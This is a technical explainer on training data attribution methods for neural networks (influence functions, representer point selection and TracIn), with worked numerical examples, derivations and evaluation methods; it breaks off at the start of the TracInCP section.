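# Representer points and gradient tracing: attributing a model's predictions to its training examples

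## What it means to attribute a prediction to training examples

Training data attribution traces a model's prediction back to the examples the model learned from. An attribution method takes a trained model, one of its predictions and the training set, and gives each training example a score meant to capture how much it mattered to the prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe the aim as sharing out credit and blame. Practitioners use the scores to find wrong labels, trace odd predictions to unusual data, and spot examples that an attacker has planted.

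The subject began in statistics, with the study of how far a single outlier can shift a regression line (for ordinary least squares, arbitrarily far). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied one of the tools from statistics, influence functions, to neural networks. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced representer point selection, which writes a network's output as a weighted sum over the training examples. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up how each training step changed the loss on the example whose prediction needs explaining. That example is usually called the *test example*, though it need not come from a test set.

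### How a model learns from an example

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*, written θ. A *loss* measures how wrong the output is on one example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. The *gradient* of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

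*Stochastic gradient descent* repeats that move many times. At step t it takes one training example $z_t$ (in practice a small batch of them), computes the gradient of the loss on it, and updates the parameters:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \nabla_\theta L(z_t, \theta_t)$$

The *learning rate* $\eta_t$ sets the length of the step. Engineers usually save a copy of the parameters, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals.

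A model with a single parameter is small enough to follow by hand. It receives a number f and predicts θf, with loss ½(θf − y)², where y is the correct answer. The training set has two examples:

- A, with f = 1 and y = 1
- B, with f = 2 and y = 0

The test example has f = 3 and y = 3. Setting θ = 1 fits both A and the test example perfectly, while only θ = 0 fits B, so A should help the test prediction and B should hurt it.

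The gradient of the loss on any example here is (θf − y)f. Suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient on A is −1, so a step on A raises θ to 0.1. The gradient on B is now 0.4, so a step on B lowers θ to 0.06. After many such steps, with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, θ settles at 0.2, where the prediction for the test example is 0.6 and the test loss is 2.88.

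The value 0.2 is a *stationary point*, meaning that the gradient of the training objective is zero there. Every minimum of a smooth loss is a stationary point, but so are maxima and saddle points. At 0.2, the gradient is −0.8 on example A and +0.8 on example B, and the two cancel. Representer points and influence functions both depend on this cancellation. Real networks seldom reach a stationary point because, as Pruthi and colleagues point out, engineers rarely train them to even moderately precise convergence.

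A larger classifier passes its input through many layers to produce a list of numbers, the *last-layer features*. The final layer multiplies these features by a matrix of weights to produce one score per class, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Yeh and colleagues split the network just before the final layer, into a feature extractor of any depth and a linear layer on top. In the one-parameter model, f corresponds to the features, θ to the whole last layer, and the output θf to the logit.

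A *kernel* is a function that measures how similar two examples are by taking the inner product of their feature vectors. With last-layer features, A's similarity to the test example is 1 × 3 = 3 and B's is 2 × 3 = 6. B is more similar, but its label pushes the prediction in the wrong direction, so similarity alone is not enough to determine whether an example helped. Other kernels use other features. The *neural tangent kernel*, for example, uses the gradients of the model's output with respect to its parameters. In the one-parameter model, that gradient is f, so the two kernels are the same.

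### Three different questions

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as any function that gives each training example a score for its importance to a model output. This definition doesn't specify what "importance" means, and researchers define it in at least three ways. *What is Training Data Attribution?*, a page in the documentation of the quanda software library, lists all three.

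*How does the final output split among the training examples?* In the one-parameter model the quantity to divide is the prediction of 0.6. Representer points divide a logit in this way, and the shares add up to the logit exactly, provided that the last layer sits at a stationary point of an objective with a penalty on large weights. (The penalty would pull θ a little below 0.2, and the prediction a little below 0.6.)

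*How is the fall in loss during training split among the training examples?* The test loss was 4.5 at the start, with θ = 0, and 2.88 at the end. TracIn divides this fall of 1.62 among the training steps, and so among the examples used in those steps. In its idealised form, with one example per step, the shares again add up exactly to the total. They can't be computed from the final parameters alone, because they depend on the path that training took.

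An example's *removal effect* is the difference between a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Without A, training would end at θ = 0 and the test loss would be 4.5, a rise of 1.62. Without B, training would end at θ = 1 and the test loss would be 0, a fall of 2.88. The two effects do not sum to a meaningful total, because removal effects are not defined to be additive.

Whether a training example counts as important can depend on the question being asked. Pruthi and colleagues object to measuring influence by removal because it fails when the training set contains near-copies. Deleting one copy is likely to change nothing, since the remaining copies have much the same effect on the model, even though the copies together shaped the prediction. This objection is fair if one wants to know where a prediction came from, but weaker if one is deciding whether to delete the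 example, because then "nothing would change" is the correct answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd list influence functions among the estimators of the removal effect, but not representer points or TracIn.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the removal effect without retraining. Koh and Liang give a training example z a little extra weight in the training objective and work out how fast the loss on the test example changes as a result:

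$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained parameters and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The rightmost factor, the gradient on z, is the push that the example gives the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, and the test example's gradient converts that change into a change in test loss. Removing z from a training set of n examples is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the estimated effect of removing it is −𝓘/n. The derivation assumes that training has converged to the minimum of the training loss, and that this loss is twice differentiable and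 strictly convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point).

The one-parameter model meets all of these conditions. Its Hessian is 2.5, and the gradient on the test example at θ = 0.2 is −7.2.

| Removed | θ after retraining | Test loss | Removal effect | Influence-function estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.2 | 2.88 | | |
| A | 0 | 4.50 | +1.62 | +1.15 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −2.88 | −1.15 |

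Both estimates have the right sign but are too small, and the one for B is much too small. The formula describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but deleting either example removes half the training set. B also supplies four fifths of the curvature, which the formula still includes after B is deleted. With tens of thousands of examples, each one's share is normally negligible, and Koh and Liang found that estimates and retraining agreed closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

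Deep networks break these assumptions. The Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downwards in some directions, and it may not be invertible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one fix, proposed by Bae and colleagues in 2022, that replaces the training objective with one that the trained parameters minimise by construction, whether or not training had converged. The estimate then describes how the model would respond to extra weight on the example while its parameters and its predictions on the training set stay close to where they were. This can differ a good deal from the result of retraining from scratch.

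### What the signs mean

Yeh and colleagues call a training example *excitatory* for a class if its representer value is positive, meaning that it raises the class's logit, and *inhibitory* if the value is negative, meaning that it lowers the logit. In TracIn, a training example is a *proponent* if its score is positive, meaning that the loss on the test example fell when training used it, and an *opponent* if its score is negative, meaning that the loss rose.

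Hammoudeh and Lowd use "proponent" and "excitatory" as synonyms, but the terms are only sometimes equivalent. In the one-parameter model, the prediction of 0.6 is below the correct answer of 3, so raising the output lowers the loss. If the correct answer were 0, raising the output would raise the loss. For classifiers, Pruthi and colleagues note that the two sets of terms match when the model classifies the test example correctly and are reversed when it does not.

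Influence functions also have inconsistent sign conventions. In Koh and Liang's formula, a helpful example gets a negative score because extra weight on it lowers the test loss. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, drop the minus sign on the reasonable assumption that readers expect helpful examples to score high. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also flips the sign. Park and colleagues omit the minus sign but still describe the score as the effect of extra weight, so anyone who takes their formula literally gets the direction backwards. Some papers also put a minus sign in front of TracIn, which gives proponents negative scores.

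### How researchers check the scores

*Self-influence* is a training example's score on itself. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because little else in the training set supports the wrong label. Researchers therefore test a method by deliberately mislabelling some examples, ranking the training set by self-influence, and counting how many of the mislabelled examples appear near the top.

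*Case deletion* removes the top-ranked training examples, retrains the model and measures how much the prediction changes. The name comes from the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who used it for leaving out one example at a time.

Park and colleagues introduced the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which tests a whole set of attribution scores at once. For each test example, one draws many random subsets of the training set, trains a model on each, and sums the scores of the training examples in each subset. The LDS for that example is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' outputs on it. It equals 1 when the sums rank the models in the same order as their outputs do. A method's overall LDS is the average over many test examples.

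In the one-parameter model, the subsets of size one are A alone and B alone, and retraining on them gives predictions of 3 and 0. Any method that scores A above B for the output gets a perfect LDS, so two subsets are too few to test a method. Park and colleagues say that in practice the test needs 100 to 500 trained models. Scores that are positive when the loss falls must be compared with the negative of the loss, because otherwise a perfect method would get an LDS of −1.

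Working with subsets also helps with noise. Two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models, and this variation easily hides the effect of one example. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, halving the error in a measured removal effect takes about four times as many training runs. For this reason, *RL-IF* (2026), which concerns models that learn from rewards for their own actions, supplements single-example removal with an LDS over 100 subsets of 4,096 records each. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes retraining several times on each subset and averaging the results.

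Summing scores assumes that a group's effect equals the total of its members' effects. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that for groups of related examples the true effect is often larger than that total. The LDS measures how well scores predict the behavior of retrained models, which is what influence functions are designed to estimate. A low LDS for TracIn or representer points shows that the scores are a poor substitute for retraining, but it does not show that they divide the loss or the logit incorrectly.

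## Representer points: splitting a logit among the training examples

Without a penalty on large weights, training left the one-parameter model at θ = 0.2, where the gradients on A and B cancel. This condition determines θ but doesn't determine how to divide 0.2 between the two examples, because their gradients add up to zero. Adding a penalty whose gradient is proportional to the weights makes the division possible. At a stationary point, the weights are then proportional to the sum of the gradients on the training examples, which has one term per example.

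Results of this kind are called *representer theorems*. Yeh and colleagues started from a version that Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola published in 2001. It covers models built directly on a kernel and describes the global minimum of the training objective. Deep networks are not built this way, and finding their global minimum is difficult, if not impossible. The version for neural networks needs a linear last layer and applies at any stationary point, not just the global minimum.

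### The theorem and its proof

Write $f_i$ for the last-layer features of training example i, as a column of numbers, and $\Theta_1$ for the matrix of last-layer weights, with one row per class. The logits of example i are then $\Phi_i = \Theta_1 f_i$. If $L_i$ is the loss on example i, the training objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i + \lambda \lVert \Theta_1 \rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert \Theta_1 \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared last-layer weights, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers call this penalty L2 regularisation or weight decay, and the theorem needs it only on the last layer. Theorem 3.1 of the 2018 paper states that at any stationary point of this objective, the logits of any test example t are

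$$\Phi_t = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, f_i^\top f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i}$$

The proof is short. At a stationary point, the gradient of the objective with respect to the last-layer weights is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Theta_1} + 2\lambda\Theta_1 = 0$$

Moving the sum to the other side and dividing by 2λ gives

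$$\Theta_1 = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Theta_1}$$

The last-layer weights affect $L_i$ only through the logits $\Phi_i = \Theta_1 f_i$. By the chain rule, $\partial L_i/\partial \Theta_1$ is therefore $(\partial L_i/\partial \Phi_i)\, f_i^\top$. Substituting this writes the weights as a sum of training features, each with its own coefficient:

$$\Theta_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i f_i^\top$$

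Multiplying both sides by $f_t$ turns the left side into the test example's logits and the right side into the sum in the theorem.

Every step is exact. The proof uses only the last layer's gradient, so the earlier layers need not have converged.

Each $\alpha_i$ has one entry per class, so a training example can raise the logit of one class while lowering another's. Yeh and colleagues call the product $\alpha_i f_i^\top f_t$ the *representer value*, while Hammoudeh and Lowd use that name for $\alpha_i$ alone. The weight $\alpha_i$, the example's *global importance*, is the same for every test example. The inner product $f_i^\top f_t$ is the local part, and the product of the two is large only when both factors are.

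For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), the weights have a simple form. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives class j on training example i, then

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1 - p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}\ \text{ if } j \text{ is the label of } i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{-p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}\ \text{ otherwise}$$

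Suppose the model gives a training image labelled "cat" the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The image's weights for the three classes are in the proportion 0.3 to −0.2 to −0.1. In many networks the last-layer features are never negative, and neither are their inner products, so a training example can only be excitatory for its own label and inhibitory for every other class. An example that the model classifies with near certainty has weights close to zero, even if it strongly influenced the network earlier in training. The largest weights go to examples that the model still fits badly, so Yeh and colleagues could also use the weights to look for wrong labels.

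### The worked example

Take λ = 0.25 in the one-parameter model. The objective becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\theta)^2\right] + 0.25\,\theta^2$$

Its derivative is 3θ − 0.5, so the minimum is at θ = 1/6 instead of 0.2. The constant 1/(2λn) equals 1, so each α is the correct answer minus the prediction. The model predicts 1/6 on A, where the answer is 1, and 1/3 on B, where the answer is 0.

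| Training example | α | Similarity to the test example | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 3 | +2.5 |
| B | −1/3 | 6 | −2.0 |
| Total | | | 0.5 |

The model's prediction for the test example is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5, which equals the sum of the two contributions. A is excitatory and B is inhibitory. B is twice as similar to the test example as A is, but its contribution is smaller in magnitude because the model fits it better.

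Deleting an example and retraining changes the prediction here by less, in size, than that example's share. We keep the factor 1/n in the objective at ½ so that the balance between the penalty and the remaining example stays the same. Without A, θ falls to 0 and the prediction falls by 0.5 to 0, although A's share was 2.5. Without B, θ rises to ½ and the prediction rises by 1.0 to 1.5, although B's share was −2.0.

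The discrepancy arises because removing one example also changes the other's weight. Without A, the model can fit B perfectly, so $\alpha_B$ goes from −1/3 to 0, and B's contribution of −2.0 disappears along with A's 2.5. Without B, the model fits A better, so $\alpha_A$ drops from 5/6 to 1/2 and A's contribution shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5. A representer value is an example's contribution to the logit of one trained model. It doesn't include how the weights of the remaining examples would change, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing that example.

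The size of the shares also depends heavily on λ. Making the penalty ten times weaker (λ = 0.025) hardly changes the model, with θ at 0.196 and the prediction at 0.59, but the shares grow to about +24.1 and −23.5. Anyone comparing raw representer values from two models needs to check that both used the same λ.

### Other versions of the formula

Hammoudeh and Lowd write the penalty as λ/2 times the squared weights, so their α has λn in the denominator instead of 2λn. The two versions differ only in how λ is scaled.

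The version in the appendix of the TracIn paper has a more serious problem. It takes the derivative of the loss at the test example instead of the training example, so every training example gets the same weight and the ranking depends only on feature similarity. In the one-parameter model, that weight would be 2.5, giving A a score of 7.5 and B a score of 15, for a prediction of 0.5. B would look like the most helpful example even though it pulls the prediction down. This is presumably a misprint, because the TracIn paper's experiments rank training examples by the size of $\alpha_{ij}$ as the 2018 paper defines it.

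*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) omits the minus sign, which would swap excitatory and inhibitory examples. It also gives the derivative with respect to the last-layer features, but the proof requires the derivative with respect to the logits.

### Explaining a model that is already trained

Most networks do not satisfy the theorem's condition when training ends, and the formula fails badly if one applies it anyway. For example, the one-parameter model trained without a penalty has θ = 0.2 and predicts 0.6. With λ = 0.25, the formula gives A a share of +2.4 and B a share of −2.4, which sum to 0. In general, if the gradient of the penalised objective is g instead of zero, the sum of the shares differs from the logit by $g f_t/(2\lambda)$. With λ = 0.001, which Yeh and colleagues used in one experiment, the leftover gradient is multiplied by 500.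 This is why they ask for a stationary point "with high precision".

An engineer who controls the training run can add the penalty from the start and finish with a few precise steps on the last layer. For a finished model, adding the penalty and retraining the whole network could produce a model that behaves differently from the one in need of explanation. Yeh and colleagues instead keep the earlier layers fixed and refit only the last layer. The refit aims at the original model's own outputs, in place of the labels:

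$$\min_{\Theta_1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(\Phi_i^{\text{given}}, \Phi_i\big) + \lambda\lVert\Theta_1\rVert^2$$

The loss in this objective must be *suitable* to the network's activation function, which turns logits into final outputs. Yeh and colleagues call a convex loss suitable if every set of parameters that minimises it reproduces the original model's final outputs. For the softmax, the cross-entropy between the original and refitted probabilities is suitable. They also constructed a suitable loss for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the same theorem can also split a hidden layer's activity among the training examples.

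With the features fixed, this objective is convex, and the penalty guarantees a single minimum. Stochastic gradient descent is too noisy to reach it exactly. Yeh and colleagues recommend either L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, or gradient descent with a *line search*, which searches for a good step size at each iteration. They start the optimisation from the original weights. A smaller λ keeps the refitted model closer to the original, but the optimisation may take longer to converge.

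Refitting to the model's outputs changes what the weights mean. The derivative of the new loss is the refitted probability minus the original one, so an example's weight for a class is now

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij}^{\text{given}} - p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}$$

The label no longer appears. The one-parameter model shows how much this can matter. At θ = 0.2 the original outputs are 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B. Refitting to them with λ = 0.25 gives θ = 1/6, the same value as before, and so the same prediction of 0.5. But $\alpha_A$ is now 0.2 − 1/6 = 1/30 and $\alpha_B$ is 0.4 − 1/3 = 1/15, which makes the shares +0.1 for A and +0.4 for B. Both examples are excitatory, and B gets most of the credit for a prediction that its label pulled down. (Many different sets of weights can produce the same θ, and therefore the same logits.)

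In a classifier that fits nearly all its training labels, the original outputs nearly match the labels, so the two procedures should give similar results. They differ on the training examples that the model gets wrong. For their label-correction experiment, Yeh and colleagues trained directly on the labels, with the penalty included.

### How close the refitted model is to the original

Yeh and colleagues checked the procedure on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They refitted the last layer with λ = 0.001 and compared the actual class probabilities with those computed from the sum of representer values. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the procedure took less than a minute.

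That result shows that the optimiser got close enough to a stationary point for the sum to reproduce the prediction. It is weaker evidence that the explanation fits the original model in detail, because most of the probabilities lay close to 0 or 1, and a high correlation is easy to get with values so spread out. The check also can't distinguish a sensible division from a poor one, since +2.5 and −2.0 add up to the prediction of 0.5 just as +0.1 and +0.4 do.

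The refit model's logits can differ from the original's even where the probabilities match, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The original logits could therefore have any sum. After the refit, each training example's weights sum to zero across the classes, and so do the logits of every test example.

Pruthi and colleagues warn that the resulting scores may be unfaithful to the original model. For example, in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (2021), Sui, Wu and Sanner refitted a ResNet (a common deep image classifier) on CIFAR-10 with four values of the penalty strength λ, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and each time listed the top three training images for the same test image. The list changed at every strength, and the three images from the weakest penalty appeared in none of the other lists.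 Since λ is a setting of the explanation method and not part of the original model, it is hard to justify picking one list over the others.

Sui and colleagues' variant avoids the refit by expanding the last-layer gradient around nearby parameters, but it needs the inverse Hessian again. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) extends the theorem to other penalties. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) refits the last layer as a support vector machine, so most training examples get a share of exactly zero.

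### Excitatory and inhibitory images

The evidence in the 2018 paper is largely example images. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs, until it was over 90 percent accurate on test images. They then looked at the training images with the highest and lowest representer values. For a photograph of three grizzly bears, the top excitatory images showed similar-looking grizzlies. For a rhino, the inhibitory images included elephants and zebras that resembled it. Influence functions did about as well on the bears but found nothing useful for the rhino.

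A preliminary test on film reviews gave similar results. For a negative review, the most excitatory training example was another negative review. The most inhibitory was a positive review that used many negative words to describe a character in the film.

The model misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. All 12 had the same four training images among their most inhibitory examples for the antelope class. Each of the four showed antelopes but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels had trained the model to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appeared beside something larger. They suggested cleaning up such images or allowing several labels per image. The model also classified one of the four images as a deer, which led them to check the training images of antelopes. It had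 misclassified eight of those, six of them as deer.

Finding four ambiguous labels in a large dataset is useful whatever caused the mistakes, but it is less certain that those labels caused them. Sui and colleagues found that representer values rank the training examples in nearly the same order for every test image in a predicted class. On CIFAR-10, four test images of one class had the same top three training images, in the same order. The weights $\alpha_i$ and the features $f_i$ do not depend on the test image, and images of one class tend to have similar features, so the same few training examples repeatedly rank highest. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that these tend to be the examples with the highest loss.

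The four images might therefore rank high for almost any antelope, including the 166 that the model classified correctly. Comparing the lists for the correctly classified and misclassified antelopes would help to test this, as would retraining without the four images. The images also account only for the low antelope logit, not for the higher deer logit. Both logits are sums over the same training examples, so one could subtract the antelope logit from the deer logit and rank the examples by their effect on the difference.

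The conference reviewers of Yeh and colleagues' paper had similar doubts. One thought the method was valuable for debugging but was not convinced that it explained individual predictions, because the images come without a reason and the viewer has to supply one. This reviewer wanted a heat map showing which part of a training image made it inhibitory. Another proposed a form of case deletion, in which one removes the top 5 percent of examples, then 10 percent, and so on, retraining each time until the model gets the test example wrong.

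The paper does contain a kind of heat map, but for the test image. A *sensitivity map* shows how strongly the logit responds to a small change in each pixel, which makes it the derivative of the logit with respect to the input $x_t$. Since $\alpha_i$ and $f_i$ do not depend on that input, the derivative splits in the same way as the logit:

$$\frac{\partial \Phi_t}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \,\frac{\partial (f_i^\top f_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

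Each term is a map of the pixels that make the test image resemble one training image. For a photograph of a zebra, the overall map concentrated on the face. Among the maps for the top four training images, the one for the image with the clearest view of a zebra's face focused most on the test zebra's face, while the others put more weight on the background. A photograph of a moose gave a similar result. Two examples are weak evidence, but the split is exact for the refitted model.

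### Speed, and influence values of zero

The clearest advantage of representer points in 2018 was speed. After the refit, one can store the weights and features of all the training examples. Each new test example then takes only one pass through the network and one inner product per training example, while influence functions require a long calculation with the Hessian for every test example. Yeh and colleagues timed both methods on 50 test images from each dataset.

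| Dataset | Influence functions, per test image | Representer values, per test image | Refit, done once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 s | 0.10 s | 7 s |
| Animals with Attributes | 173 s | 0.19 s | 12 s |

One reviewer called this efficiency the main reason for their enthusiasm. The speed gap with influence functions has since narrowed. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a 2022 method by Schioppa and colleagues that speeds up influence functions by three to four orders of magnitude, about the size of the gap on CIFAR-10.

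Yeh and colleagues also reported a numerical problem with influence functions. For more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the influence of every training example was exactly zero, so the examples could not be ranked. For roughly another 200, the largest value was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. The same problem occurred in a small two-dimensional example with two widely separated classes, where representer values still identified training points near the boundary between the classes.

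The formula for influence multiplies everything by the gradient of the loss on the test example, which is close to zero when a model is right and almost certain. The resulting influence values are therefore also close to zero. This is correct as a measure of how the test loss would change, but useless to someone who wants to know which training examples support a confident prediction. Measuring influence on the logit instead of the loss is part of the remedy, and Pruthi and colleagues point out that influence functions can do this too. However, the gradients on confidently fitted training examples are also close to zero, so changing the target may not be enough.

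### What the split leaves out

The representer point method treats the last-layer features as fixed, although the training examples shaped them. An image that helped an early layer learn to recognise stripes may have contributed a great deal to every later zebra prediction, but its share of a zebra logit is close to zero if the model now classifies that image with near certainty. Pruthi and colleagues see no clear way to extend the method to the lower layers, because a stationary point for the whole network is much harder to compute.

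This omission can hide important examples. In earlier experiments, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that some attacks on the training data were plainly visible in a network's last layer, while others showed up only in the first, even with the same architecture and dataset. They also quote a 2022 paper in which Yeh and other colleagues concede that relying on last-layer similarity "leads to inferior results".

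The method also explains a logit but not the loss. A logit is a sum of the training examples' shares, but the loss is a curved function of the logits and has no natural division. In the one-parameter model, the loss on the test example is ½(2.5 − 2.0 − 3)² = 3.125. Multiplying out the square produces a term containing both A's share and B's, and the theorem gives no rule for dividing it between them. However, computing a logit's shares does not require the correct answer, so the method also works on new, unlabelled inputs.

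## TracIn: adding up the loss changes made by each training step

TracIn takes the total drop in the test example's loss during training and divides it among the training examples. It works from the history of the training run, so it needs neither a stationary point nor a penalty on the weights. Pruthi and colleagues derive the practical version in four stages, starting from an exact score that is almost never possible to compute.

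### The ideal score

Suppose every training step uses a single example, and the engineer already knows the test example z′ when training starts. The engineer can then measure the loss on z′ before and after each step. The *ideal TracIn score* of a training example z adds up the falls in this loss over the steps that used z:

$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \big[L(z', \theta_t) - L(z', \theta_{t+1})\big]$$

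Suppose we train the one-parameter model from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1 and no penalty, taking one step on A and then one on B. The test loss starts at 4.5. The step on A raises θ to 0.1 and lowers the loss to 3.645, so A is a proponent with a score of +0.855. The step on B lowers θ to 0.06 and raises the loss to 3.976, so B is an opponent with a score of −0.331.

The two scores sum to 0.524, which is exactly how far the loss fell over the two steps. Pruthi and colleagues prove that this always happens. Over a run of T steps with n training examples,

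$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracInIdeal}(z_i, z') = L(z', \theta_0) - L(z', \theta_T)$$

Each step uses exactly one training example, so adding the scores over all examples is the same as adding the loss changes over all steps. The intermediate losses cancel, leaving the difference between the first and last losses. This does not require a smooth loss or a converged model.

But the shares go to the right examples only if each parameter change comes from one example alone. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the derivation assumes gradient descent without momentum. With momentum, each step includes part of the earlier steps. The shares would still add up, but an example would get some of the credit or blame for those earlier steps.

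The scores also depend on where training started. Long runs from θ = 0 and θ = 1 would both end at θ = 0.2, but in the run from θ = 1 the test loss would rise from 0 to 2.88, so the scores of A and B would have to sum to −2.88 instead of +1.62.

The scores also depend on the order of the examples. At θ = 0 the model fits B perfectly, so if B comes first, its step changes nothing and its score is 0. In the original order, B's step does harm only because A's step has already moved θ. TracIn attributes all of that harm to B because it counts only the immediate effect of each step.

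### From a loss change to a dot product

The second stage replaces the measured loss change with an estimate from slopes. If a step is small, the loss on the test example changes by roughly its gradient times the change in the parameters:

$$L(z', \theta_{t+1}) \approx L(z', \theta_t) + \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta_t)\cdot(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)$$

In gradient descent, the change in the parameters is $-\eta_t \nabla_\theta L(z_t, \theta_t)$. Substituting this and summing over the steps that used z gives the score that Pruthi and colleagues call TracIn:

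$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test example. The formula assumes small steps and plain gradient descent. The slope estimate still works for other optimisers, but the formula has to use their update rules instead.

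At θ = 0 the gradient is −9 on the test example and −1 on A, so A's first-order score is 0.1 × 9 = 0.900. At θ = 0.1 the gradient is −8.1 on the test example and 0.4 on B, so B's score is −0.324. The scores sum to 0.576, about 10 percent more than the actual fall in test loss of 0.524.

The difference comes from the curvature of the test loss, which is 9 here. The estimate leaves out half the curvature times the squared step, which is 0.045 for A and 0.007 for B. This makes both steps look better than they were. The same happens wherever the test loss curves upwards along the step, so the errors can build up over a run instead of cancelling. But they shrink quickly as the step size gets smaller. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate for the first step on A would be off by about half a percent.

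Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a network with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. They compared the estimated and actual loss changes at every training step for 100 random test images, and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence that the estimates can be used to distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones, at least in a small network. It is weaker evidence that the scores add up to the right total, because estimates that were all double the actual changes would still correlate perfectly with them.

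Later measurements suggest that the first-order estimate is similarly accurate in a language model. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) found that the estimate for one training step of GPT-2 was generally within 10 percent of the true change in loss. Adding the curvature term brought the error below 4 percent.

Step size affects the accuracy of first-order estimates more for the loss than for a logit in a linear classifier. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by the exact effect of one step on a simple linear classifier of clothing images, and compared the result with the first-order ranking. As the steps grew, the two rankings agreed less for the loss but still agreed closely for a logit. A linear classifier's logits are linear in its parameters, so the first-order estimate of their change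 is exact.

### Dividing a batch among its members

In practice, each training step uses a batch of b examples and updates the parameters using the average of their gradients. Pruthi and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide the actual loss change among the examples in a batch. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that dividing it equally would not work because it would treat examples that made the prediction worse the same as those that improved it.

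For example, suppose the one-parameter model is at θ = 0.1 and takes one step on a batch containing both A and B. The average gradient is −0.25, so θ rises to 0.125 and the test loss falls by 0.200. Splitting this decrease equally would give each example +0.100, even though B's gradient pushed θ down, which would raise the test loss.

The first-order estimate avoids this problem because it is already a sum over the members. Each one's share is its own dot product divided by the batch size:

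$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta L(z', \theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_t)$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step t. In the example, A gets +0.365 and B gets −0.162.

Wang and colleagues later gave this division a firmer basis in the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff. Each player's share is the average amount they add when players join one at a time, taken over all possible orders. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions that together define a fair split, including that the shares add up to the total and that equal contributors get equal shares.

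Applied to the actual loss change in the example, the rule gives A +0.359 and B −0.160, close to the first-order shares. Computing such values exactly means trying every subset of the batch, which is hopeless for a batch of a thousand. In the first-order estimate, however, what an example adds doesn't depend on which others are present, so its Shapley value is simply its TracIn share. (Wang and colleagues call the sum of these shares "TracIN-Ideal", a name that the original paper reserves for the actual loss changes.)

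### TracInCP: using saved checkpoints

Computing TracIn still means replaying the whole training run, with the parameters and the batch at every step. The practical form, TracInCP, uses k saved checkpoints:

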